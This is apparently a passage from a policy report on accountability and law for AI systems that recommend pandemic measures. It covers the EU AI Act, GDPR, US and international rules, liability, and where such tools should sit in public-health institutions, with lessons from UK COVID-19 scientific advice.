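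Even blame does not require foreseeing the exact harm. A driver who knows her brakes are worn can foresee that she may not stop in time, even if she cannot predict whom she will hit. Developers are often in a similar position. For example, if an agency reused EpiWorld's Omicron lessons against a new virus, a weak response would be foreseeable, because the system's developers had already seen one in simulation.

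People have more control over how the rule is set up and used than the second premise implies. An official can refuse a recommendation, and somebody chose to use the tool and decided which measures it could propose. If the rule stays fixed after training, developers can run it on thousands of simulated epidemics before anyone relies on it, and so learn a lot about its behaviour even if they cannot read its reasoning.

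Matthias's argument fits better when a system keeps learning or acts without approval. Eva, the Greek border-testing system, did both, but health officials still set its supply of tests, and its designers chose how it would learn.

A defender of the argument could reply that an official's control is often only nominal. A governor with 20 minutes and no independent projection has little basis for refusing a proposal. This is a good reason not to put all the blame on her. But whoever gave her the tool without the time or staff to check it could have foreseen the result.

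A recommended measure may sometimes cause harm for which nobody deserves blame. Developers might test a rule thoroughly and officials might question its advice carefully, but a new virus could still spread in a way that no expert had imagined. Human advisers can make equally innocent mistakes, so the lack of blame in such cases is not due to machine learning. The government would still be accountable, because the minister would have to explain the decision to parliament and the state could compensate people harmed by the order.

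### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

A more common difficulty is that many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, which makes it hard to say, even in principle, who is morally responsible for any harm that results. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980).

At least four parties contributed to Lombardy's error. The region sent incomplete records, the institute's rule for blank fields made the gaps harmful, the government gave R great influence over the tier, and the minister signed the order. Each could truthfully say that the shops would have stayed open if one of the others had acted differently. An automated recommender would add the simulator's developers, the people who set the objective and perhaps a commercial supplier.

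Blame may also fall on the person nearest the harm. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator with little real control over an automated system can take the blame and so protect the reputation of the technology and its makers. Adam and colleagues see the same danger in AI for public-health surveillance, where developers, suppliers, data managers, epidemiologists, authorities and users share responsibility until something goes wrong.

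The person most at risk of being blamed for a pandemic recommender's bad advice is probably a mid-level epidemiologist, not the minister. If the person who reviews EpiWorld's unsafe proposals has ten minutes for each one and cannot see the simulator's assumptions, she will be held responsible for a bad closure that she had little chance of preventing. Ministers have more power to refuse a proposal, and they have press offices to defend them.

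Officials can also shift blame the other way, from people to the machine, as Fontana did. This is worse for accountability, because nobody can question an algorithm in parliament or make it resign. Whenever an official blames the algorithm, a forum should ask who chose it, who supplied its data and who decided to act on its output.

Assigning roles in advance helps with both problems, but only if people have the means to carry them out. The "silence means assent" rule made the regions responsible in advance for checking the institute's figures, but it worked badly because a region could approve an estimate by doing nothing. A better rule would require a named official to sign the data each week, show her how many fields were blank, and let her delay the calculation until somebody had corrected them. It would then be fair to blame her if she signed without looking.

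### The official who says no

Accountability must also cover officials who reject good advice. Suppose an automated system recommends closing schools on Monday, and the minister keeps them open. Hospitals fill up, and a later analysis estimates that the closure would have prevented 200 deaths. The minister should have to explain her refusal, just as she would have to explain an unnecessary closure.

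A fair assessment of her refusal depends on her reasons. If she thought that another month of lost lessons would do children more harm than the tool's objective allowed for, she made a value judgement that her office entitles her to make. Parliament and voters can disagree with it, but she did not misuse the tool. If her epidemiologists had shown her that the tool was using week-old data, refusing may have been sensible even though it turned out badly. If she never read the proposal, or refused because closures were unpopular in her party, she has a much weaker defence.

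Officials may come to accept every recommendation if they only have to explain refusals. A minister who follows bad advice can share the blame with the system's supplier, but if she rejects good advice, the written recommendation is evidence against her. A government can reduce this pressure to accept by requiring officials to briefly record their reasons for both acceptances and refusals before anyone knows the outcome.

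Italy also had a case of open refusal. Paroni and colleagues report that in December 2020 the regional government of Abruzzo declared the region orange about a week before the national government allowed it to leave the red tier. Whether this was reckless depends on what the regional government knew about its hospitals. But an identifiable government made the decision publicly, so people knew whom to question, whereas a minister who quietly delays a recommended closure for a week may never have to explain the delay.

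The table shows one way a government could divide these duties for four kinds of failure. In every case, the minister who signed the order should also answer to parliament for the whole decision.

| Failure | Who should explain | To which forum | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data: blank fields make R look too high | The office that supplied the records, and the agency that decided how to treat the gaps | The health minister and the national audit office | Immediate correction and review of the measure; an outside check on future data; discipline for anyone who ignored written warnings |
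| Wrong simulator: the public stops being cautious, which the model did not allow for | The developers, for their assumptions and tests, and the agency head who approved the tool | An independent scientific panel that reports to parliament | Suspension and retesting; a contract penalty if the supplier hid a known weakness |
| Contested objective: the formula gives no weight to lost schooling | The minister who approved the weights, or the agency head if the agency kept the supplier's settings without asking | Parliament, and eventually voters | New weights; loss of office if parliament or voters reject the choice |
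| Ignored warning: an official rejects good advice, or follows bad advice after staff have objected | The official who decided, and the advisers, for how clearly they gave the warning | A parliamentary committee or a public inquiry | Criticism or removal if the reasons were poor; no penalty if they were sound at the time |

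## What the law requires

Existing law determines who may order a recommended measure, though a government can choose who must explain it. Legislatures give emergency powers to particular office-holders, such as a health minister or a state governor, and expect them to use their own judgement. In England, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 lets a minister restrict people's movements and gatherings only if the minister considers the restriction proportionate to its aim. A recommender can help the minister form that view, but its output does not legally count as the minister's view.

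### Limits on handing over the decision

English law lets civil servants take many decisions in a minister's name, because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. Whether the same principle covers software is unsettled. Parliament has sometimes expressly permitted automated decisions. The Social Security Act 1998, for example, allows a computer to decide benefit claims if an official is responsible for operating it, but the 1984 act has no such clause.

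A computer-generated decision can fail in law if no official made it. In the Australian tax case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an official entered details into a template, and a computer produced a letter that appeared to waive the interest on a man's tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. A shop owner could make the same objection to a closure order that software had issued by itself. The objection would fail if a statute had made the closure automatic, as Germany's emergency brake did.

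A minister also cannot lawfully commit herself to following a tool whatever the circumstances, which lawyers call fettering a discretion. She may have a general practice of accepting its proposals, as long as she remains willing to make exceptions. Accepting 26 proposals in a row would therefore not be unlawful in itself, but an e-mail telling her staff to issue every proposed order without asking her would be much more damaging in court.

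Legislatures are also limited in how they can delegate power. In October 2020 the Michigan Supreme Court voted four to three to strike down a 1945 law that the governor had used to issue pandemic orders. The majority held that the law gave her legislative power with too little guidance on how to use it. A statute that required a governor to follow a recommender would be open to a similar challenge, especially if a private supplier had set the recommender's objective.

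Some laws also require written reasons. From November 2020, Germany's infection-protection law required pandemic ordinances to include a general justification and normally to expire after four weeks. Citing a plan's top score would be a poor justification unless the authority could explain what the score measured.

### How a court would review the measure

A court reviewing a school closure would ask whether it was lawful, not whether it was the best choice. If the closure interfered with a protected right, European courts would usually test its proportionality in four steps:

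1. Did the closure have a legitimate aim, such as protecting hospitals?
2. Could it help to achieve that aim?
3. Would a less restrictive measure have worked about as well?
4. Did the benefit justify the harm to the people it restricted?

Judges largely deferred to governments on these questions in 2020. In *Dolan*, a businessman challenged England's first lockdown, arguing among other things that the health secretary had fettered his discretion by announcing five tests for lifting it. He lost in the High Court and the Court of Appeal, which held that the 1984 act authorised a national lockdown. The court treated the balance between public health and other interests as a political judgement for a government accountable to Parliament. A minister who had weighed a recommender's proposal against other advice could expect similar deference.

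But judges are less deferential when officials have overlooked something important. In *Gardner* (2022), two women whose fathers had died in care homes challenged the government's policies of March and April 2020 on moving hospital patients into care homes. The government argued that it had followed expert advice. The High Court found no evidence that ministers or their advisers had considered the risk from patients without symptoms, although scientists had already said that such people might spread the virus, and it ruled against the government for that reason.

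A minister who relied on a recommender could lose on the same ground, for example if its developers had published a warning that the decision rule performs badly against a new disease and nobody in the ministry considered that warning before closing schools. The minister could not answer the claim just by showing that the tool had recommended the closure. She would have a much better defence if her officials had told her about the weakness and she had recorded why she acted anyway.

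In *Bridges* (2020), the Court of Appeal considered a Welsh police force that had used facial-recognition software without checking whether it was biased by race or sex. The manufacturer had kept the relevant details confidential, but the court held that this did not relieve the police of their own duty under equality law. A health ministry using a system like EpiWorld, whose inputs include the racial make-up of each state, would need to make a similar check, even if the supplier claimed trade secrecy.

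American courts apply a stricter test when a measure burdens certain constitutional rights. In November 2020 the US Supreme Court blocked New York's limits of 10 or 25 people at religious services in areas with high infection rates. It noted that the state could have tied the limit to the size of the building. If a recommender could propose only fixed limits, a state could not use the recommender's ranking to show that no milder measure would have worked.

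A recommender could also help a government in court. If officials keep the tool's projections for several measures, with the assumptions behind them, judges can see which alternatives the minister considered. A single proposal with a score would be much weaker evidence.

### Does the EU AI Act cover a measure for everyone?

Most of the requirements in the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems. The act's definition of an AI system expressly includes software that generates recommendations, so it clearly covers a learned recommender, but it is much less clear that such a system counts as high-risk.

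A system can fall into that category in two ways. The first is by being one of certain regulated products, which include many medical devices. EU guidance on medical software covers only programs that benefit individual patients and excludes those that aggregate population data, so a recommender for a whole region would probably not qualify this way. The second is by having a use listed in the act's *Annex III*, which covers eight areas and is available in full at artificialintelligenceact.eu.

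| Area | Closest listed uses | Would a system that proposes closures for everyone fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people, or inferring their traits or emotions | No |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components for road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, water, gas, heating or electricity | No, because the list omits hospitals and schools |
| Education | Deciding who gets a place, assessing students, detecting cheating | No, because closing every school does not select among pupils |
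| Employment | Hiring, dismissing, monitoring or assigning tasks to workers | No, although a closure may stop them from working |
| Essential services | Granting or reducing public services; dispatching emergency services; emergency triage | Arguable |
| Law enforcement | Assessing possible victims, offenders or evidence | No, unless police used it to predict who would break a curfew |
| Migration and borders | Assessing the health risk that a traveller poses | Only if it singles out individuals |
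| Justice and democracy | Helping judges apply the law; influencing votes | No |

The case against coverage is that the list mostly concerns decisions about individuals. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive and give examples that resemble a pandemic recommender. A system that identifies flood-prone regions and suggests ways to reduce the danger falls outside the list. So does one that flags an incoming group of travellers for testing or quarantine, if everyone in the group is treated the same. The AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help service, also places predictions of risk by location outside the law-enforcement area. Similarly, a tool that proposes closing every school in a district does not assess individual pupils.

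The argument that Annex III covers policy recommendation systems starts with its wording on essential services. It includes systems that public authorities use to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" such services, and under the draft guidelines a system can meet this description without assessing any person's eligibility. The Commission's examples of essential services include healthcare and childcare. Closing all nurseries or postponing non-urgent surgery, if a system proposed it, would reduce those services for thousands of people.

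The act's purpose also supports covering software that recommends pandemic policy. Recital 58, in the copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu, justifies including ambulance dispatch systems because they make decisions in situations critical to life and health. It would be strange to regulate software that sends out one ambulance but not software that proposes suspending routine surgery across a country.

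Judging by the text, a recommender that proposes only population-wide measures is probably not high-risk. The draft guidelines describe essential services as ones that individuals apply for or receive, and their examples of high-risk systems in this category concern individual eligibility or access. However, the reasons for regulating ambulance dispatch apply at least as strongly to such a recommender.

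Additional functions could make a policy recommender high-risk. In the guidelines, a wildfire system becomes high-risk if it gives clear recommendations about where to send firefighters, even when staff make the final decision. A policy recommender that also gave ambulance services recommendations about where to send their crews would probably be high-risk for the same reason. The European Commission would treat several tools as one system if their joint outputs materially influenced an individual decision, but a genuinely separate school-closure tool could remain outside the high-risk category. Classification depends on the system's intended use, so a minister's signature would not affect it.

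Eva, the Greek border-testing system, is harder to classify. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management* puts a system on the list if it selects people within a group for different treatment because of their individual features. Eva used travellers' personal details to choose whom to test, which suggests that the list covers it. But in practice it nearly always grouped travellers by country, so its designers could argue that it assessed groups and only sampled people within them.

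The European Commission published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026, so they may still change. Jones Day expects regulators to use them as a benchmark even though they are not binding (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk*, 2026). The Commission acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The Commission can also add uses to Annex III, but only within the eight existing areas and only if the risk is at least comparable to that of the uses already listed. It could plausibly add population-wide restrictions on healthcare or childcare under essential services, but curfews would be harder to fit into any area.

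### What high-risk status would add

The main added requirement would be human oversight. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

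These duties would rule out the worst arrangements, such as a reviewer who cannot see the assumptions behind a proposal or has no power to reject it. They only partly address Green's criticism of human oversight, because a ministry could train its reviewers without measuring how many bad proposals they catch.

Article 27 would require a public body to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment must describe how and how often the body will use the system, which groups it could harm and how, who will oversee it, and what the body will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain. Before using a system that recommends school closures, for example, officials would have to describe how closures might affect disabled pupils or children without internet access. A written assessment would make it easier to see whether officials had neglected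 such harms, but they could still complete it and then ignore it.

No recommender has to meet these duties yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that they start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. It attributes the extra burden on companies partly to delays in preparing technical standards. According to the National Law Review (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. It changes several other annexes but not the list in Annex III.

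If a public body such as a ministry starts using a high-risk system before December 2027, it and the supplier have until 2 August 2030 to comply, unless the system's design changes significantly. A pandemic could easily arrive before then. Even after that date, Article 46 lets national regulators temporarily authorise a high-risk system before it has passed the usual conformity assessment, for exceptional reasons such as protecting life and health. That exception makes sense for an urgent medical tool, but it could also allow a poorly tested recommender into use when officials have the least time to examine it.

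The act requires organisations that use AI to take measures to support their staff's understanding of it, whatever the system's classification. The duty was stronger before the European Parliament and Council amended the act, when organisations had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding.

### Automated decisions and personal data

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A curfew has legal effects, but the article covers only decisions that a system reaches by processing the affected person's personal data. A recommender working from a district's total case count processes no data about a particular café owner, so the article does little to protect that owner.

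A government might not avoid Article 22 by arguing that a minister made the decision if the minister routinely signed off the system's recommendations. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Most population-wide measures would still fall outside Article 22 because they do not use personal data.

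Article 22 fits Eva better, because Eva used personal data to select travellers for testing without human approval. Their isolation while they waited for results could well count as a significant effect. EU or national law can still authorise such decisions if it provides suitable safeguards.

The usual safeguard, a right to have a person review one's case, also suits decisions about individuals better than policies for a whole population. An official can check whether Eva misread a traveller's form. But if a recommender has overestimated R for a whole city, reviewing one resident's case would leave the mistake in place for everyone else. Residents need a review of the estimate and the order, which a court or a parliamentary committee can require.

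### Rules in the United States

US federal policy uses a broader definition than the EU's list. Memorandum M-25-21, issued by the White House budget office (OMB) in April 2025, calls an AI system "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil liberties, access to education, or health and safety. The decisions need not concern one individual. A recommender would almost certainly qualify if the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention based a quarantine order mainly on its output.

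The memorandum requires agencies to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train operators and provide human oversight and a way to appeal where appropriate. It gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that didn't. But a senior AI official in the agency can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or seriously obstruct critical operations, and an epidemic would be an obvious reason to request a waiver. An agency could also try to avoid the requirements by claiming that its experts' judgement, not the tool's output, was the principal basis for the order.

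More importantly, the memorandum binds only federal agencies, whereas governors and local health officers order most closures. State laws on government AI vary and were often written for other uses. Connecticut's 2023 law requires an inventory of state agencies' AI systems and an assessment, focused on unlawful discrimination, before an agency deploys one. Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires agencies to tell people when they are interacting with AI. The public would therefore learn of a chatbot on a health department's website, but not of a recommender that only the governor's staff can see.

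Emergency powers could weaken even a well-written state law. Depending on the state, a governor might waive the required assessment of a recommender the same day she starts using it, under the power to suspend laws that Campbell and colleagues describe. Legislators could prevent this by exempting AI safeguards from suspension, or by requiring agencies to complete the assessment before any emergency.

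The executive order of 11 December 2025 against some state AI laws set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state laws in court and called for legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself, and this one directed officials not to propose overriding lawful state rules on a state's own purchase and use of AI. A state can therefore regulate its own recommenders with relatively little risk from this order. A state law that imposed duties on every developer would be a more likely target.

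### International law

The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain the most concrete international rules for pandemic measures. Article 43 lets a state go beyond the World Health Organization's (WHO) recommendations, but it must base its decision on scientific principles and the available evidence. Its measures may not restrict international traffic or intrude on people more than reasonable alternatives that would protect health equally well. If a measure significantly interferes with traffic, for example by delaying travellers for more than 24 hours, the state must send the WHO its reasons and the scientific information within 48 hours.

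A recommender's output would not meet this duty by itself. If a government closed a border on a system's recommendation, it would have to produce the data and assumptions behind the projection and explain why testing travellers would not be enough. It might struggle to do so in two days if only the supplier could run the model. The regulations contain much less about domestic measures such as closing schools, beyond a general duty to respect human rights.

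The WHO Pandemic Agreement, which member states adopted in May 2025, has no specific rules on automated advice about public measures. Its principles include using the best available science and evidence. It expressly gives the WHO no power to order lockdowns. The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect, and countries could not begin signing it until they had agreed an annex on sharing pathogens and the resulting benefits.

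The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has a convention on AI that could fill part of the gap in the AI Act. It covers public authorities' use of AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and it has no closed list of high-risk uses. It would require governments to assess risks and to give affected people enough information to challenge decisions that rely substantially on AI. A curfew based on an automated recommendation fits this wording far more easily than that of Annex III of the AI Act.

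But the convention needs five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories, the most recent from June 2026, but only one ratification, made on 15 May 2026 by the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member. The EU declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act. The convention may therefore add no duties for suppliers of population-wide recommenders, although it would for the public authorities using their systems.

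### Who could be sued

Someone harmed by a recommended measure would usually sue the government first, because a public authority signed the order. A successful judicial review may end the measure without bringing the claimant any compensation. In England, a claimant who wants damages has to prove more than unlawfulness, such as negligence or a breach of human rights. Businesses generally have an even weaker claim if the closure was lawful. In March 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice refused to compensate a hotel and restaurant owner for income lost in the first lockdown. Shops in Lombardy had a better argument, because the minister had annulled the order that closed them.

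American states are also generally immune from claims for damages unless they consent, and the federal government keeps its immunity for discretionary policy choices. Individual officials have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a clearly established right. Using a new kind of software would not change that protection. A governor who imposed a limit on worship that courts had already struck down could not defend herself by saying that a recommender had proposed it.

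Families who lost relatives because a government acted too late would face a different obstacle, which is proving that earlier action would have saved those particular people. Prosecutors in Bergamo, the Italian province hit hard in early 2020, investigated the former prime minister and health minister for failing to impose a local red zone. A modelling study estimated that an earlier one would have prevented 4,148 deaths. In June 2023 a special court for ministers dismissed the case, finding no proof that the 57 victims named in the accusation were among those 4,148. This was a criminal case, and a civil court may accept a lower standard of proof. But a family suing over an ignored recommendation would have the same difficulty, because a model can estimate how many people a closure would have saved but not which ones.

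Suing the supplier will soon become easier in Europe, though mainly for physical harm. A 2024 EU directive treats software, including AI, as a product whose maker can be liable for defects even if it was not careless. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence and, in some technically complex cases, can presume that a defect caused the harm. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property, but not a shop's lost sales. A supplier could also argue that its system only gave advice. In 2021 the Court of Justice held that printing harmful health tips did not make a newspaper a defective product. The comparison is weaker now that software is expressly a product, but no court has decided how that ruling applies to a recommendation that a minister chose to follow.

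In the United States, a supplier might claim the government contractor defence, which is strongest when the government approved precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. A company that sold a standard recommender whose objective it had chosen itself would have trouble meeting the first condition. The federal PREP Act shields companies and officials from many claims over drugs, vaccines and medical devices used in a declared emergency, but software that proposes closing schools is probably none of these.

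The government may have the most practical claim against a supplier, under their contract. If the contract requires the supplier to disclose known weaknesses and keep every version of the decision rule, a ministry can recover money when the supplier hides a failed test. If the ministry instead agreed to limit the supplier's liability to the price of the licence, taxpayers may have to pay for most of the harm.

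## Where the tool should sit in public-health institutions

A government could leave a recommender with an outside supplier, such as a company or a university. It can avoid some disputes with suppliers by running the tool itself, but it then has to decide where in government to put it. The main candidates are the health agency, an independent advisory body, and the office of the president or prime minister.

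| Placement | Speed | Expertise | Independence | Who can question the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health agency | Fast, because the data arrive there | Strong on disease, weaker on economics | Limited, since the agency answers to the health minister | Its own epidemiologists; other ministers only if they see the workings |
| Independent advisory body | A day or two slower | Broad, if it has permanent staff | Greatest | Outside scientists, and the public if it publishes |
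| Leader's office | Fastest | Often thin | Least | The leader's own staff |
| Outside supplier | Quick to install, slow to change | Strong on software, variable on epidemics | Separate from ministers, but has its own commercial interests | Whoever the contract allows |

No government is known to have tried a tool that recommends closures in any of these places, so the judgements in the table rest on how scientific advice worked during COVID-19. Britain's record is especially useful because a public inquiry questioned the people involved.

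### Lessons from British scientific advice

A health agency's epidemiologists are the most likely to notice that a laboratory has counted the same tests twice, but getting what they know to ministers is difficult. Hallett (2025), in *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, the second volume of her inquiry report, reports that Public Health Wales normally reached ministers only through the chief medical officer. Mark Drakeford, then first minister, could not rule out that hearing from the agency directly would have changed what his government did. In Northern Ireland, the health department did not give other ministers the minutes of its scientific advisory group. Michelle O'Neill, then deputy first minister, told the Inquiry she was still unsure whether officials had briefed her on their reading of SAGE's work or on the views of their UK counterparts. However, Hallett found no evidence that Northern Ireland's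 politicians had asked for the papers. If a department like this ran a recommender, the education minister might receive a proposal to close schools and have no way to examine it.

SAGE, Britain's scientific advisory group, brought in more kinds of expertise. One of the chairs of its modelling group estimated that reaching a consensus delayed advice by "at most two calendar days", a delay Hallett considered worthwhile. But independent advisers still tried to guess what politicians would accept. John Edmunds, a modeller, said that his group was slow to study lockdowns in detail in early March 2020 because it was unclear whether they were politically acceptable. The Institute for Government's *Decision making in a crisis* (2020) also lists political influence on SAGE's work among the reasons lockdown did not come earlier. A recommender would have the same fault if its developers left out measures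 they expected ministers to reject.

SAGE also meets only in emergencies, and most of its participants were unpaid. A recommender needs maintenance in the years between pandemics, so an advisory body that ran one would need a permanent, paid staff.

The leader's office weighs health advice against the government's other concerns. The UK Government plans to put its taskforce for a long emergency in the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of other departments. That coordinating role makes the Cabinet Office a sensible place to bring advice together, but it is a poor reason to put the model there too. In January 2021, officials distributed a simplified "toy model" to teach departments how epidemics behave, and the Treasury modified it. Angela McLean, who co-chaired the modelling group, worried that the Treasury might use it to make decisions. She had already found serious flaws in another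 Treasury model and had no confidence in the department's ability to adapt even a simple one.

The prime minister's office poses a risk similar to the Treasury's. A leader's staff could rerun a recommender with different weights until it proposed the measure the leader wanted, and nobody outside the building would know. The leader could then present the result as neutral expertise. British ministers said they were "following the science", or something close to it, at 15 of the 30 press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April 2020. Hallett concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' responsibility for their own decisions.

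An outside supplier can offer skills that a small agency lacks. But two physicians argue in a 2026 commentary, reported in CIDRAP's *Oversight, standards needed for ethical integration of AI into public health systems*, that public-health bodies are adopting AI tools haphazardly and without adequate vetting. They add that suppliers and agencies often downplay the risk of false health information. A university is under less commercial pressure but may run out of money. One grant scheme that helped pay for the modelling at Edmunds's institution lasted at most 18 months, while the epidemic lasted more than two years.

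It is probably best to divide the work. The health agency should run the recommender, because it has the data and the epidemiologists. An independent body should evaluate it and maintain a second model. The central taskforce should receive both sets of results and economic advice, but should not be able to change the settings. A supplier can build the software if the agency can run and alter it without help. This spreads responsibility across several bodies, so the government would have to name in advance who answers for each part.

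### Good advice that ministers did not take

Wherever the tool sits in an institution, it cannot make a leader act. By September 2020 Britain had excellent data, including a random survey of infections. According to Harvard Public Health's *Even great data couldn’t solve the UK’s COVID woes*, models estimated that infections were growing by 2% to 7% a day, enough to double every 10 to 35 days. SAGE called for tighter restrictions, including a short lockdown. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, chose milder measures, such as a limit of six people at gatherings, and England did not lock down until 5 November.

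Johnson was weighing economic harm, which SAGE did not assess. The Treasury's advice on that harm was one-sided. A September briefing for the chancellor called a short lockdown "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. A month later Johnson was still asking for "SERIOUS economic analysis".

A recommender run by the health agency could repeat this split if its proposal arrived as health advice and a separate paper argued against it. Hallett wants the government to develop a single model that combines epidemiological, health and economic effects. The Treasury's chief economic adviser thought such a model would be unworkable, partly because nobody could predict how people would behave. Both views are relevant to a recommender because its objective has to combine these effects somehow, and using a crude proxy such as stringency does not remove the uncertainty.

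### The estimate of 23,000 deaths

The Inquiry itself showed how a projection can reach the public without its conditions. Its executive summary said modelling had "established" that a mandatory lockdown on or immediately after 16 March 2020 would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000. Others repeated the claim with similar confidence, including the BMA, the doctors' trade union, whose article *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* says that modelling "shows" it.

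In February 2026, *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, by Britain's Office for Statistics Regulation, criticised the words "established" and "would have been reduced" for overstating the certainty of a model that depended on unavoidable assumptions. It also objected that the summary misdescribed the scenario. Neil Ferguson, whose team produced the estimate, confirmed that they had modelled both the voluntary measures of 16 March and the lockdown as starting a week earlier, on 9 and 16 March respectively. Moving only the lockdown would presumably have prevented fewer deaths.

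In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the Inquiry's secretary, accepted that "established" was too definitive and pointed out that the main report used more careful language. But he said the finding about the timing of lockdown rested on all the evidence and still stood. He also noted that the academic paper behind the estimate had not made the role of the voluntary measures clear.

Other critics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, went further, arguing that the Inquiry presented speculative modelling as settled fact (Johnston, 2026, *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved*). Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths and intensive-care occupancy had peaked by 10 April 2020, which was not quite what policymakers had expected, and that a week matters a great deal. An error of a few days is serious when estimating the effect of one week.

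These criticisms weaken the number more than the finding. Restrictions that start a week earlier in a fast-growing epidemic will usually prevent many infections, whether or not anyone can say how many. But the regulator's letter came three months after the report, and the regulator had no statutory power over the Inquiry. A correction that slow would come too late to affect a decision to close schools. Anyone who passes on a recommender's projection should therefore state the comparison next to the number, for example "about 23,000 fewer deaths if both the advice and the lockdown had come a week earlier".

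Ministers misread projections during the pandemic too. Hallett describes how the UK government used draft worst-case scenarios to help justify the second lockdown. The press and some politicians then attacked the modellers when events did not match these supposed predictions.

### The Johns Hopkins proposal

The most detailed plan for managing such tools comes from Campbell and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Outbreak Response Innovation. Their framework is for American government and covers AI decision support in general, from forecasts to advice on measures. It has six phases:

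1. Define the problem. Elected officials, health leaders, emergency managers and community representatives agree which decision the tool will support, who will use it, and what would follow from a wrong decision.
2. Build and validate the model. Developers use representative data, test accuracy for different groups and places, and document the model's limits. Independent experts review it before use.
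3. Fit it into existing work. The agency trains users, tests the tool, and sets out how people will check and override its output.
4. Use it in the emergency. Experts check outputs before high-stakes decisions, and officials keep the final authority.
5. Monitor and adapt. Staff compare predictions with events and adjust the model.
6. Review it afterwards. The agency asks whether the tool was useful, what failed, and what unintended effects it had.

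Alongside these phases, the government must tell the public when AI informs a decision and provide a way to challenge it. Agencies need a system for reporting and investigating suspected errors, like those hospitals use for medical accidents. They should also decide in advance what would lead them to retire a model, such as poor performance, changed conditions or a better tool. Community boards with paid members would have real decision-making authority.

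Campbell and colleagues illustrate the plan with a state health department that uses a model to predict demand for hospital beds two to four weeks ahead during the flu season. Epidemiologists review every forecast before it reaches the governor's office. When the model predicts a shortage in the north of the state, officials move patients and send mobile medical units. Then a more severe strain appears, and the model underestimates admissions because it was trained on milder seasons. The epidemiologists notice within 48 hours, correct the forecasts by hand and warn decision-makers.

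This is a sensible sequence, but the example names no state and gives no data, so the 48 hours is only illustrative. The epidemiologists would also struggle to spot the error that quickly from the forecasts alone, because they couldn't check the first forecast for two weeks. They would need a separate source, such as the share of infected people being admitted to hospital.

A forecast of hospital beds is also easier to correct than a recommendation to close or open schools. Suppose the forecast is based on one in 100 infected people needing a bed, and the new strain puts two in 100 in hospital. An epidemiologist can double the forecast by hand. To correct a recommendation to keep schools open, she would have to rerun the decision rule with the higher severity, and she would have little reason to trust the new answer if the developers had never trained the rule on such a disease.

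The framework suggests that officials log their disagreements with the model and that developers use them in retraining. Unless somebody first checks who was right, this could train a recommender to propose what officials already prefer. The framework also bars AI from ever deciding autonomously. Taken literally, that would have ruled out Eva's daily choice of which travellers to test in Greece, even though Eva has better evidence behind it than any recommender for closures. The evidence better supports a rule that requires human approval for general restrictions but allows small automated choices within limits that officials set.

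The proposal is a viewpoint article, and nobody has reported trying the framework. Campbell and colleagues are cautious about what it could achieve. They cite studies in which countries with better governance scores did not consistently have better health once researchers accounted for other factors, and they warn that ethical guidelines and oversight bodies often fail to change daily practice.

### Tools now under construction

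On 21 September 2026, the University of Oxford announced PANDAI, a three-year project with an €8 million EU grant. According to the Leverhulme Centre for Demographic Science's *€8 million Horizon Europe grant to launch next-generation initiative*, the team will train a large model on disease reports and travel, climate, veterinary and genetic data, then test it on insect-borne viruses, influenza and mpox. Officials will be able to try measures such as local lockdowns on a simulated population before using them.

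These simulations will produce projections, with all the weaknesses of a simulator, although the announcement describes them as assessing the "real-world impact" of measures. PANDAI may also make recommendations. According to its entry in CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, it will give policymakers an "actionable recommendation toolset".

That entry does not specify who will approve the objective behind the recommendations, who will evaluate them independently, or when an agency should stop using the tool. PANDAI has only just begun, and the WHO's European office is leading work on the system's requirements and structure. This is a good time to settle those terms, because changing them will be harder once health ministries have built their procedures around the software.

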